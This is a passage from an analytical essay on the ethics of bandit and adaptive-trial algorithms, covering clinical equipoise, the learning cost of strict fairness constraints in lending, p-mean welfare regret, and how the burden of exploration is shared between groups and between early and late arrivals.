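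One could object that combining the experts' opinions produces a collective opinion in favour of A, which brings back Royall's problem. London replies that a weighted average of experts is not a sensible guide. Suppose two experts agree that the weather in Beijing has no bearing on a patient in New York. The first thinks it 80% likely that Beijing is hot today and 80% likely that A is the better drug, and the second puts both at 20%. Their average gives A a 50% chance of being better. If Beijing turns out to be hot, the average rises to 68%, because the expert who predicted heat now gets more weight and also favours A. If Beijing is cold, it falls to 32%. Neither expert thinks the weather should affect the choice of drug, so neither has reason to follow the average.

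Sim finds London persuasive on unequal odds but thinks the argument doesn't explain why a trial should change the odds for patients' sake if every treatment in it is acceptable. Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, similarly argues that while real uncertainty remains, no patient gains or loses by being assigned to a particular group. He thinks adaptive trials benefit the research system, and that dropping a treatment once it is known to be inferior is more clearly consistent with equipoise than adjusting the odds is.

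London answers that patients in an adaptive trial have a better chance of getting what experts will eventually recognise as the best treatment. Where this is true, patients have a good reason to prefer such a trial, but it doesn't follow that they are owed the better odds. Under E2, a trial with fixed odds would be just as permissible.

### The exchange of 2026

The dispute resumed in August 2026. Baas, Pin and a large group of colleagues, including London, urged researchers to justify their choice of design on ethical grounds instead of defaulting to fixed odds, in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (2026). The statistician Colin Begg responded with a commentary that called response-adaptive randomisation "explicitly unethical", according to *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026).

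They reply that Begg's reasons assume that equipoise means a perfect 50/50 balance of uncertainty. Experts may all be certain and still disagree. They are also rarely divided evenly, either when a trial starts or as results come in. Requiring an even split would make it unethical to assign patients to a treatment that 40% of experts favour. The authors argue that if those experts may give the treatment to their own patients every day, a trial may assign some patients to it at random.

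The reply refutes the claim that unequal odds are wrong in themselves. But its example is an easy one, because few people would doubt that a treatment favoured by 40% of experts is acceptable. If a trial keeps shifting its odds, support may fall to 4%, and the organisers then have to decide whether those few are careful sceptics or doctors who have failed to keep up.

### Fixing the point in advance

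With a stopping rule, the organisers make that decision before the results can influence it, by writing down how strong the evidence of benefit, harm or futility must be for the trial to end. Baas and colleagues describe such rules as specifying when continuing would expose participants to harm that the evidence has made avoidable. Until then a doctor may use either treatment, but afterwards should offer everyone the better one.

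A trial might compare two drugs with recovery rates near 50% and check the results after every 100 patients on each drug, up to 500. If the organisers stopped whenever the difference passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance, they would have about a 14% chance of declaring a winner between equally good drugs. One standard rule keeps that chance at 5% by requiring a larger difference at every check than the usual test does. Under this rule, the trial would stop after 100 patients per drug only if one drug led by about 17 percentage points, but a lead of about 8 points would be enough after 500.

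The rule also lets experts say in advance what would change their minds. Freedman's test is whether any open-minded clinician would still favour the losing drug, and the answer is easy to distort once careers and money depend on it. If the sceptics agree beforehand that a lead of 17 points after 100 patients would persuade them, they can't easily raise the standard later.

No threshold removes the difficulty. With a lead of 15 points at the first check, the trial continues, and another 100 patients may receive a drug that already looks worse. But stopping early can make the estimate of the drug's effect less precise or introduce bias. No rule can cover every danger, so a monitoring committee must still be free to respond to unexpected ones, although Baas and colleagues warn that departing from the plan without a clear safety reason can make the results uninterpretable.

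Such rules may be rarer than one would expect. The rejoinder cites a 2016 review that found planned interim checks of this kind in only 74 of 54,752 registered trials.

### When the uncertainty is the algorithm's own

A bandit algorithm can violate equipoise even though it changes its choices as evidence comes in, because its uncertainty comes from its own data and can differ greatly from that of experts. A new dosing system may have no record of what happens at ten times the standard dose. UCB would treat that dose as promising until someone tried it, though any pharmacist could say it was dangerous. The hospital may not experiment on patients merely because the system lacks data.

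After 50,000 patients, the system's records may also clearly show that drug B is worse, while doctors who haven't seen them still disagree about which drug is better. Freedman's standard is about informed clinicians, so the hospital can't rely on that disagreement or preserve the uncertainty by leaving the records unread.

Even good data may not settle disagreements among experts. A bandit algorithm usually maximises a single number, such as the recovery rate, but Freedman stresses that doctors weigh effectiveness against side effects and much else. Nardini (2014), in *The ethics of clinical trials*, adds that patients can hardly be indifferent between invasive surgery and a course of pills. An algorithm may therefore have narrow confidence intervals for recovery while people still have good reasons to disagree about which treatment to choose.

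Engineers might try to imitate a divided profession by training several models and treating their disagreement as equipoise. But models trained on the same records can share the same gaps, and their disagreement may come from random differences in training. The experts in London's account, by contrast, have each studied the evidence and would treat a patient based on their opinion.

In a more faithful version, doctors would list, for each kind of patient, the treatments that at least some informed specialists would recommend. The algorithm would set the probability of assigning each treatment on that list, and rules fixed in advance would determine when a treatment had to be removed. London's argument would then permit almost any bandit algorithm, including UCB. However, the system could never discover a good treatment that no expert had yet thought worth giving.

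Equipoise helps the lender much less. In a trial, the options are treatments for one patient, and every patient gets a treatment that some expert would choose. The lender's options are three different people, two of whom get no loan. If loan officers honestly disagreed about which group was the best risk, then under London's argument about mixtures any set of chances would be acceptable, and the lender could refuse group C every day. FairBandits forbids this by requiring equal chances while the groups' confidence intervals overlap. Equal regard might forbid it too, but the ban would then rest entirely on that principle and not on disagreement among experts.

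### What a platform owes

A website that tests two headlines has no patients, and no profession exists whose members could responsibly disagree about which one to show. Requiring expert support for each headline would be unreasonable, since the worst likely result is that someone reads a dull article. Miller and Brody's distinction between roles suggests that such a platform owes its users less than a doctor owes a patient, because users have not entrusted their health to it.

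A platform that experiments on its users may also owe them a valuable research question. Under Miller and Brody's rules, a study without one can't justify even minor risks. A hospital comparing two drugs easily meets this requirement. A company that varies its feed to find out what keeps people scrolling late at night may not, even if each version would be harmless in a single visit. No one could apply the framework to platforms without first settling whether commercial value could ever be enough.

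A chatbot that answers questions about medicines is closer to the medical case, and the ban on impermissible gambles gives its developer a clear and workable rule. The developer should not test a reply that no competent pharmacist would give, even on one user in a thousand, which would be 10,000 people if the service has 10 million users. Where competent pharmacists would differ, for instance over how strongly to urge someone to see a doctor about a mild symptom, the developer could vary the replies and learn from the results.

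The same chatbot also makes choices where expertise matters little, such as how formal or how long its answers should be. For these choices, users' preferences matter more than any professional's, so asking what reasonable experts would recommend is the wrong test. A developer who borrows the medical standard must therefore decide which subjects and kinds of answer can do the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, and apply it to those.

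## What strict constraints cost in learning speed

δ-fairness, the rule against favouring worse applicants, costs nothing once the lender knows the repayment rates. Its price is the extra time it takes to learn them. If a fair lender needs a few times as long as an unconstrained one, the delay may be worth it. If it needs ten thousand times as long, the every-decision view is much harder to defend, because the people who arrive in the meantime also have a stake in what the system learns.

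### A ladder of nearly equal groups

Joseph and colleagues proved in 2016 that the delay can be severe. With k arms, an unconstrained learner such as UCB can start to do well after a number of rounds on the order of k. On some problems, every δ-fair learner keeps losing a fixed amount per round for on the order of k³ ln(1/δ) rounds. For a fixed δ, the orders of magnitude are:

| Arms | Unconstrained learner | δ-fair learner, worst case |
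|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how quickly the delay grows with the number of arms, not how many days a real lender would wait.

The problem that causes the delay looks like a ladder. With ten groups, group 1 repays either 36.7% or 40% of the time, group 2 either 40% or 43.3%, and so on up to group 10, which repays either 66.7% or 70% of the time. A separate coin toss decides which of its two rates each group has. Neighbouring groups have one possible rate in common, so any two neighbours are equally good with probability 1/4. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

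1. A δ-fair lender must give equally good groups equal chances. As long as the records leave a probability of more than δ that groups 1 and 2 are equal, the lender can't favour either.
2. The same holds for groups 2 and 3, for groups 3 and 4, and so on up the ladder. All ten groups must therefore have the same chance, even if the lender is already certain that group 10 is better than group 1.
3. A group's two possible rates are 1/(3k) apart. Telling them apart takes on the order of k² loans to that group, because halving a gap quadruples the evidence needed to see it.
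4. In a lottery, each group gets only one loan in k. Collecting k² loans for a group therefore takes on the order of k³ days.

The proof is about when a lender who knew how the ladder was built could rule out a tie. This assumption favors the lender, because a real one would know less.

With ten groups, the gap between the two rates is 3.3 percentage points. After 216 loans to a group, its observed repayment rate still has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the lender needs more loans than that to tell the two rates apart. By the time each group has had 216 loans, the lottery has run for 2,160 days and lost about 0.15 repayments a day compared with always funding the best group, or more than 300 in total. An unconstrained lender doesn't have to rank neighbouring groups. About 20 loans each to groups 1 and 10 will usually show which of those two is better, and mistaking group 9 for group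 10 loses very few repayments.

No fair algorithm can do much better than FairBandits, the lottery algorithm described earlier, because it already matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. Over a long run, its guaranteed regret grows with √(k³T), compared with √(kT) for the best unconstrained algorithms, where T is the number of rounds. It therefore needs about k² times as many rounds to reach the same average loss, which is nine times as many for the lender with three groups and 10,000 times as many for a lender with a hundred.

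Two obvious ways of relaxing the rule also do little to speed up learning. The lower bound still holds if the rule requires only that exactly equal groups get equal chances and does not forbid favouring worse ones. Accepting a higher risk of a breach helps only a little, because the delay depends on the logarithm of δ. Raising δ from 0.1% to 5% makes a breach 50 times as likely but shortens the delay by only a little more than half.

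### Knowing what it knows

Most applicants bring a file, and how much fairness slows learning then depends on how the file relates to repayment. Joseph and colleagues connect this slowdown to an older model called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner sees one case at a time. It must either predict the expected outcome or answer "I don't know", in which case it sees a result. With high probability, all its predictions must be within a set margin of the expected outcome. Its KWIK bound is the maximum number of times it may have to answer "I don't know".

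Joseph and colleagues show how to turn a KWIK learner into a fair lender. The lender runs one KWIK learner for each group. If any learner outputs "I don't know," the lender picks from all the applicants with equal probability. If they all make predictions, the lender chains the overlapping ones as FairBandits does.

They also show how to turn a fair lender into a KWIK learner. They pair an applicant with an imaginary rival and raise the rival's repayment probability step by step. A fair algorithm may favour one of the two only if that one is more likely to repay, so the probability at which its preference switches reveals the applicant's quality. If it gives the two equal chances over a range of probabilities, it hasn't yet learned the applicant's quality precisely enough, and it loses repayments by treating unequal candidates alike. A fair algorithm therefore can't lend well until it can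 make accurate predictions about every applicant it has to compare.

This is manageable when repayment depends on a weighted sum of d features, because good KWIK learners exist for such linear problems. With k groups, the guarantee that Joseph and colleagues first derived became useful only after on the order of d³k⁶ rounds. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) reduced this to d²k⁴ with a method designed for linear problems. For three groups and ten features, again ignoring constants, this cuts the number of rounds from 729,000 to 8,100.

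Other problems take a fair learner impractically long. Suppose people repay only if they meet every item on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. Such a rule is called a conjunction. An unconstrained lender can start by assuming that all d features are on the list. Whenever somebody who lacks some of them repays, the lender crosses those features off that group's list. Each such repayment removes at least one feature, so this can happen at most d times per group. Joseph and colleagues prove that this lender's total regret stays on the order of k²d.

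But the lender is unfair while it is learning. It may refuse a good applicant from a group whose list is still too long, but fund an equally good applicant from another group.

A fair lender has to be sure that one applicant is better before favoring them, and that can take exponentially long. Suppose one group's applicants arrive in order from fewest features to most, and all of them default. Each default rules out only one new list, the one that exactly matches the applicant's features, because earlier defaults have already ruled out the shorter lists. The next applicant could therefore always be the first to repay. Suppose the lender must choose between that applicant and one from another group who has every feature, and so is certain to repay. The two might be equally good, so the fair lender must toss a coin between them, and loses half a repayment on average. This can happen about 2ᵈ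 times. For three groups and 20 features, k²d is 180 and 2ᵈ is about a million.

With infinitely many options, a fair learner may never improve at all. In one problem that Joseph and colleagues study, the learner can choose any point on a circle, and a point's quality is a weighted sum of its two coordinates. Every point has neighbours too similar to tell apart from it, so an unbroken chain runs all the way round the circle, and a fair learner has to choose at random forever. The example shows that the delay in learning can grow without limit as the options in a chain get closer together, although no lender faces infinitely many applicants in one day.

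### When strict fairness is cheap

These are all worst cases, and ordinary problems can be much easier. Zhang and Wang consider a platform that chooses one of a fixed set of video creators for each viewer, with viewers arriving at random. Each creator is clearly the best choice for some share of viewers, and two creators are almost equally good for only a few viewers. Under these conditions, an unconstrained learner's regret grows with log T. Zhang and Wang prove that requiring fairness in every round raises this to log² T, and that no fair algorithm can do better.

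Over 10,000 rounds, natural log T is about 9, so the fair learner loses roughly nine times as much if the constants are similar. The extra loss matters, but it grows slowly. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises log² T by a factor of only 2.3, while √T grows tenfold. The platform gets evidence about each creator from the viewers that creator suits, and it needs a lottery only for the shrinking share of viewers whose best choice is still in doubt, whereas on the ladder every choice stays in doubt for a long time.

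With only two options, requiring fairness may not slow learning. Zhang and Wang show that an existing algorithm, not designed for fairness, meets their rule over long enough runs if quality varies smoothly with the viewer's features.

They also ran a simulation with ten options, ten features and 5,000 rounds. The fair algorithm's regret was on the same scale as that of the ordinary learning algorithms, and it made far fewer unfair decisions. Each option had an advantage for a different range of viewers, which is the favourable case. The result shows that strict fairness can be practical, but a lender whose groups resemble the ladder should not expect the same.

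The price also depends on which rule has to hold in every round. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, require similar people to get similar chances. If p(x) is the chance of approval for someone with features x, their rule is

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for every two possible applicants. With L = 2 and credit scores that run from 0 to 1, applicants who score 0.60 and 0.65 may differ in their chance of approval by at most ten percentage points.

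Unlike δ-fairness, this rule leads to worse decisions even after learning has ended. A lender who knew everything would want to approve everyone just above the break-even point and refuse everyone just below it, but the rule forbids such a sudden jump in the chance of approval. The lender has to raise that chance gradually, and so approves some bad risks and refuses some good ones.

The best way to spread out the change depends on how many people lie near each part of the boundary between good and bad risks, and this is harder to learn when there are more features. Xue and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds, measured against the best policy that follows the rule, grows roughly with √T for up to three features. With d features, where d is four or more, it grows with T to the power (d − 2)/(d − 1), and they prove that no algorithm can do better for one common way of measuring distance.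 Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000. The corresponding figure is 10,000 with four features and about 215,000 with ten.

This result is weaker evidence against the every-decision view than it may seem. A builder who required similar treatment only of the finished policy would still have to find the same gradual boundary. Much of the difficulty comes from what the rule requires, so it would remain even if the rule applied only after learning.

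### Giving more weight to the worst-treated

δ-fairness forbids every unfair step, while ordinary regret lets good rounds make up fully for bad ones. A graded standard in between scores the whole run but gives extra weight to the rounds in which people fare worst. It suits the hospital better than the lender, because the reward in each round is a benefit to the patient treated in that round.

Let m₁ to m_T be the expected rewards in each round, calculated before any random choice. The p-mean is

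M_p = ((m₁ᵖ + … + m_Tᵖ) / T)^(1/p),

and the p-mean regret is the reward of the best option minus M_p. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 the formula doesn't work as written, and the geometric mean takes its place. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. As p falls further, the score approaches the reward in the worst round, which is the standard that economists associate with Rawls.

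| p | Two rounds, with rewards 0.2 and 0.8 | 100 rounds, one at 0.01 and 99 at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

In the second column of rewards, one badly treated patient in a hundred hardly changes the average, but at p = −2 that patient lowers the score for the whole run to 0.10.

A p below 1 also gives a higher score to a more equal distribution. If the hospital could move 0.1 from the better-off patient in the first example to the worse-off one, the arithmetic mean would stay at 0.50, but the geometric mean would rise from 0.40 to 0.46 and the harmonic mean from 0.32 to 0.42. When p is above 1, the effect reverses, and as *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) explains, the score increasingly reflects the rounds with high rewards.

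Standard UCB can do very badly by this measure. In *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (October 2025), Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury discuss a counterexample with two options, one that always succeeds and one that almost never does. If UCB tries the options in a fixed order, one particular patient is certain to get the bad one. When that option's chance of success is small enough, that patient's result keeps the geometric mean of the whole run below 0.2, even if every other patient recovers. Randomizing the order largely solves the problem. The first two patients then each have an expected reward of about 0.5, and the geometric mean over 100 rounds can be as high as 0.99.

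### What a lower p costs

Sarkar and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2025 that follows this idea. It tries all the options equally often, in random order, until one of them is clearly good, and then switches to UCB. They proved that for any p from 0 to 1, its regret per round shrinks in proportion to √(k/T), apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can achieve a better rate even for the ordinary average, so protecting badly treated patients to this degree adds almost nothing to the worst-case regret.

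For negative p, their regret guarantee was k^((|p|+1)/2)/√T, which worsens rapidly as p falls. In their simulations, regret also rose steadily as they lowered p. They suspected that very strict fairness inherently raises regret, but they had no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm might avoid the increase.

Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (July 2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, settled the question. For negative p, the best possible regret per round is on the order of

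√(k^max(1, |p|) / T),

again apart from logarithmic factors. Lowering p from 1 all the way to −1 therefore adds nothing to the order of the cost. Below −1, the number of rounds needed to reach a given level of regret grows as follows, with constants left out:

| p | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to −1 | 10 | 100 |
| −2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| −3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The lower bound comes from a problem in which one of k options works and the others do nothing. At first the learner has only a 1/k chance of choosing the working option, so each early patient can expect only 1/k of the possible benefit, which a low p penalises heavily. Only trials of the working option provide evidence about which one it is, so the learner gets evidence most slowly in the rounds when patients do worst.

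The 2026 algorithm, UCB-HARE, improves on its predecessor by putting the treatments in random order and testing those near the front more often, instead of testing all of them equally. This way it soon finds one that certainly does some good. It then pairs each exploratory treatment with that reliable one and tosses a coin to decide which of two patients gets which, so every patient can expect at least half the reliable treatment's benefit. For p at or below −1, this reduces the guaranteed number of rounds by a factor of about k.

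Sarkar and colleagues assume that no option does harm on average, though individual patients may still react badly. This is reasonable if the hospital has screened the treatments. But the p-mean can't do that screening, so it can't replace a safety limit or the requirement that some informed expert would recommend each treatment.

If nobody knows anything about k treatments, no algorithm can do better for the first patient than to choose one at random, and nothing it learns later will help that patient. At the Rawlsian extreme, where only the worst-off patient counts, running the algorithm longer therefore brings no improvement.

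### What the proofs leave to ethics

The slower learning under δ-fairness counts against the every-decision view only if the arms have some claim to fair treatment. Suppose the ten rungs of the ladder were ten drugs, and repayment were recovery. Running the lottery for 2,160 patients would lose more than 300 recoveries in order to treat the drugs fairly. Supporters of the view don't need to defend that, because in medicine the patients have the claim, and a p-mean or a limit on harm protects them more directly. The k³ result therefore counts against the view mainly in lending, hiring and similar cases, where the competing options are people.

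Even there, the constraint harms applicants as well as the lender. While the ladder's lottery lasts, applicants from group 10 get one loan in ten, although they are nearly always the best risks. An unconstrained lender would have moved most of its loans towards the top much sooner. The earlier defence of the lottery was that losing a fair draw wrongs nobody. That is harder to accept after thousands of rounds, when many good applicants have had only an even chance against people the lender knows are worse risks.

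How much a delay matters also depends on how different the options are. In the earlier dosing example, about 2,150 patients received the standard dose before the system could give everyone the slightly safer new one, and this delay led to about 20 additional adverse events. Many people would accept that harm to protect patients from a new dose that might have been much worse. If the new dose had prevented most of the deaths from a serious illness, the same delay would be far harder to justify.

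The worst-case theorems show that on some problems, no amount of engineering will keep fairness in every decision from slowing learning substantially. They don't show that the delay is prohibitive in general, and a lender can't use them to work out which kind of problem it has. Early lottery results will give some indication. A lender with three groups whose repayment rates differ by ten points is in a much better position than one with a hundred groups spaced a fraction of a point apart.

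A lender on the ladder could still learn faster by tolerating small mistakes. If the rule let it favour one group over another that was better by no more than five percentage points, the evidence needed about each group would depend mainly on that tolerance, and the total would grow roughly in proportion to k instead of k³. Zhang and Wang use a similar tolerance when they count unfair decisions in their test with real wines. They ignore profit differences below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2, because such small gaps may reflect measurement errors.

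A tolerance lets some applicants lose out to slightly worse ones, which strict supporters of the every-decision view will reject. But on a ladder of a hundred groups, the two rates the lender has to tell apart differ by a third of a percentage point. Few applicants would think a difference that small justifies a million rounds of lottery, and repayment records are rarely accurate enough to detect it.

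## Who bears the cost of exploration

A learning system can keep its total losses small and still impose nearly all of them on the same people. Regret doesn't measure this, because it only totals the losses. The p-mean from the last section gives extra weight to the worst-treated patients, but its value is the same whether those patients come from the whole population or all have the same disease. People who accept some exploration as necessary for learning still have to decide who should bear the losses it causes.

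### Two groups and one new drug

Baek and Farias (2021) study this question in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, using what they call a grouped bandit. People arrive from several groups, each with its own available arms, and the learner pools everyone's results. A group's regret is the total reward its members lose compared with always getting the best arm available to them.

Their simplest example has two groups and three arms, which could be a hospital's patients and drugs. Half the patients have kidney disease. Patients without it take a drug with an average benefit of 0.7 on some scale. That drug is unsafe for kidney patients, who take another with a benefit of 0.5. Either group could take a new drug, which in fact does nothing. The hospital knows how well the old drugs work but has to find out about the new one.

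Each test of the new drug causes a loss of 0.5 for a kidney patient and 0.7 for any other patient. Results from the two groups are equally informative, so the hospital keeps its total losses lowest by testing only kidney patients. The other patients benefit from the evidence without being tested. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, had already shown that in several kinds of bandit problem, a learner that can see other people's results can free ride on them and keep its own regret below a fixed amount, however long it runs.

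Baek and Farias prove that the hospital example follows a general pattern. In the long run, under any policy with the lowest possible total regret, the pooled data doesn't help the group whose best available arm is worse than every other group's. That group's members lose as much as they would if the hospital treated nobody else.

UCB produces this result without anyone intending it. In the version Baek and Farias use, the upper end of a drug's range rises slowly while nobody takes the drug. When it passes 0.5, the next kidney patient gets the new drug, and the result lowers the upper end again. It rarely reaches 0.7, so the other patients stop getting the drug. In a simulation of 3,000 arrivals, this happened after about 200.

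The conflict arises only when both groups have access to an option that is bad for both. If the new drug had a benefit of 0.6, kidney patients would take it for their own good, and the other patients would learn from them without making anyone worse off. If the groups had no drug in common, neither could learn about its own options from the other.

### Dividing the losses

Baek and Farias look for a fairer division in the theory of bargaining. They first work out how much each group would lose if the learner served that group alone. The group's gain is the amount by which pooling reduces this loss. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the gains:

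kidney patients' gain × other patients' gain.

The policy with the least total regret leaves one group with no gain, so the product of the two groups' gains is zero, the same as for a policy that helps nobody. Nash proved that only the solution that maximizes this product meets four conditions: neither group can gain more without the other gaining less, groups in identical positions gain equally, and the solution stays the same if one group's gains are measured in different units or if options the parties would not have chosen are removed.

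In the long run, a learner has to test the new drug about 2 ln T / gap² times, where T is the number of patients and the gap is the drug's shortfall from the best alternative. With 3,000 patients, the formulas give roughly these figures:

| How the hospital learns | Tests on kidney patients | Tests on others | Kidney patients' loss | Others' loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group separately | 64 | 33 | 32 | 23 | 55 |
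| Pooled, least total regret | 64 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Pooled, Nash solution | 48 | 16 | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Pooled, equal losses | 37 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 37 |

The Nash solution raises the total loss by about 10% on these formulas, and by 4.7% in Baek and Farias's simulation. The last row keeps the larger of the two losses as small as possible. Blanchard and Goyal (2025) pursue that goal in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* with an algorithm that assigns less exploration to groups for whom the uncertain arms look much worse than their best arm. How much this helps depends on how many arms the groups share. With 100 groups, the worst-case loss for each group is about a tenth of what it would be alone if they share all their arms, and is no lower if they share none.

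A fairer division can also reduce the overall gain by much more than it did in the hospital. Baek and Farias measure the share of the gain from pooling that is lost under the Nash solution. In randomly generated problems, the median share was 7% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. But in a lopsided design, where one group could use every arm and the others had two each, it was 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty.

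### The warfarin calculation

Baek and Farias also apply their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients from nine countries, including the dose that doctors eventually found to be right for each. The learner had to choose a low, medium or high dose based on a few facts such as age, weight and genetic variants. The regret of three racial groups, labelled A, B and C, came out as follows (the figures are multiples of the logarithm of the number of patients):

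| Group | Each learns separately | Pooled, least total regret | Pooled, Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the policy that minimizes total regret, pooling removes more than 90% of the regret of groups A and B but only about 10% of group C's. The Nash solution raises group C's gain from 7.6 to 24.6 and increases total regret by only 1%. When Baek and Farias group the patients by age instead, patients under 70 gain the least from pooling. The Nash solution raises their gain from 13.1 to 15.4 and increases total regret by about 2%.

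These results suggest that correcting a very unequal division of regret can add little to the total. But they come from a calculation, not a trial. Baek and Farias fitted a simple model to the records and treated it as the truth. The model counts every wrong dose as equally bad, although too much warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding. The regrets are totals for each group, so they don't show how much an individual patient loses.

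Even under the Nash solution, group C bears 68% of the total regret and group A bears none. The method balances what groups gain from pooling, so a group that would have lost a lot on its own can still lose a lot. Someone who thinks the groups should have similar losses would prefer Blanchard and Goyal's approach.

### When other people's data do harm

In the hospital example, the presence of other patients neither helps nor harms kidney patients. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that the presence of a majority can leave a minority worse off. In its example, users of a navigation service must cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty of the minority can take either. The service chooses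 a bridge for these users with an optimistic algorithm like UCB.

When the service learns from everyone, it has far more data on the top bridge, so it sends people who could take either bridge over the bottom one. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send those people over the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts the minority if the top bridge is better and helps them if the bottom bridge is better.

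Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably achieve the better of the two results. The bridges differ so little that the service can't tell during the run which is better. Any algorithm will therefore do badly in one of the two cases, and in that case the minority's regret will grow with the square root of the number of users.

But the losses in this example are tiny. In a run of a million users, about 2,500 have a choice of bridge, and each one who takes the worse bridge loses 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the minority can lose at most 2.5 altogether. The example proves that extra data can make a group worse off, but it gives no reason to expect large harm.

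Baek and Farias reply that the difficulty comes from making the bridges more alike as the run gets longer. If the difference between them stays fixed, the majority's presence can only help in the long run. But this comparison ignores losses that become negligible over a long run, including those of the earliest users. Anyone who objects to disregarding early harm to individuals has the same reason to object to this comparison.

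### Learning from variety

Raghavan and colleagues also describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, who would rather have whatever looks best now. The greedy rule avoids this, but it can get stuck on a bad choice, as the lender did after one default. It does much better when its cases vary enough.

Suppose a news site uses an article's length and topic to predict how much a reader will like it. If every article it showed on a favourite topic were also long, the site couldn't separate the effect of length from that of topic. But if the articles available to each reader vary a little at random, some of the site's choices will differ mainly in length and others mainly in topic. The site can then learn the effect of each feature while always showing the article it predicts the reader will like most.

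The proof assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of features, that the same weights apply to every option, and that every feature varies slightly at random. Then a greedy learner that updates its estimates in batches does almost as well as the best possible algorithm, averaged over the possible weights. Its regret grows no faster than the cube root of the number of users (100 for a million users), ignoring constants and logarithms. The minority's regret is also close to the lowest that any algorithm could achieve, with or without the majority's data.

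The lender's problem doesn't meet these conditions, because the applicants within each group look identical and the lender learns nothing about the other groups from a loan to one. A news site might meet them, so its builders should check whether ordinary choices already provide enough evidence before they ask any reader to put up with deliberate exploration. If the features vary only half as much, the batches in the proof have to be four times as large.

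### Early and late applicants

Sharing exploration equally between groups still leaves a difference between people who arrive early and people who arrive late. Gupta and Kamble, whose bank knew only its applicants' ages, compare two rules for dealing with it. Let xₜ be the size of applicant t's loan, from 0 to 1, and let d(s, t) measure how much applicants s and t differ. The constant K sets how fast loans may change as people become less alike. Fairness-across-time requires

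|xₜ − xₛ| ≤ K × d(s, t) for every two applicants,

while fairness-in-hindsight requires

xₜ ≥ xₛ − K × d(s, t) whenever t applies after s.

If two people have the same file, d is zero. Fairness-across-time then requires identical loans, while fairness-in-hindsight allows the later loan to be larger but not smaller.

Under fairness-across-time, the bank can rarely use what it learns, because it must keep repeating its first guess. If the best loan for an 18-year-old could turn out to be either 0.2 or 0.8, no first guess is right in both cases.

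Gupta and Kamble's algorithm for fairness-in-hindsight, Cautious Fair Exploration, starts by giving every applicant the same small loan. This continues until one explanation of who repays is more than T times as likely as any other given the records, where T is the number of applicants. The bank then adopts the best lending rule under that explanation, but still lends everyone at least the initial amount.

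This caution may greatly disadvantage early applicants. Suppose there are a million applicants and the evidence from each loan is proportional to the loan's size. Ignoring constant factors, the bank would lend about the first 14,000 applicants only 0.1% of the maximum. If the evidence is instead proportional to the cube of the loan's size, it would lend about the first 440,000 applicants roughly 3% of the maximum. In both cases, even the safest borrowers in the early group would get only these small loans.

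An early applicant might resent a later one with the same file who gets a loan thirty times as large. Gupta and Kamble answer that the bank treated the early applicant fairly compared with everyone it had dealt with so far, and that new laws seldom change past rulings either. This is a reasonable defence when the bank couldn't have known better, but it doesn't excuse learning more slowly than necessary. The defence also applies only where people agree on which decisions are more favourable. That is true of loans, since a larger one is better for the applicant, but not of drug doses, since a larger one may be better or worse for the patient.

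### Early and late patients

Medicine has had a similar dispute over response-adaptive randomisation, which raises patients' chances of getting whichever treatment has done better so far. Early patients might have a 50% chance of getting drug A and late patients a 90% chance. If A is better, people with the same illness have had very different prospects because of when they enrolled. Sim reports that the clinical researcher Scott Saxman considers this unjust.

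Christopher Palmer replies that treating later patients better is "what medical progress is all about anyway". Sim objects that nobody decides when patients will fall ill or how medical advances will reach them over time, but investigators design a trial and have to justify the differences it creates. Palmer also suggests that early patients can take comfort in knowing that people in trials tend to do better than people outside them. Sim answers that this doesn't address fairness among the people in the trial.

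A better defence appeals to fair procedure. The same rule applies to every patient, giving them odds that favour whichever drug looks better on the day they enrol. John Rawls argued that some procedures, such as an honest bet, make any result fair. Others need a separate check on the result, since a criminal trial can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Sim thinks an adaptive trial may be of the second kind, in which case a fair method of setting the odds would not be enough to justify giving patients such different prospects.

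But equal odds probably would not help the people Saxman is worried about. A trial with fixed odds would leave early patients with a 50% chance of getting the better drug and lower late patients' chance to 50% as well. It would also move the inequality to the end of the trial. Daryl Pullman and Xikui Wang, whom Sim cites, note that the last patient in such a trial has only a 50% chance, while the first patient treated afterwards has a much higher one.

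The complaint is stronger when the order of arrival isn't a matter of luck. If patients could choose when to enrol, some would still have to go first for others to gain by waiting, and Sim adds that the sickest often can't safely wait. The worst odds would then fall mainly on them.

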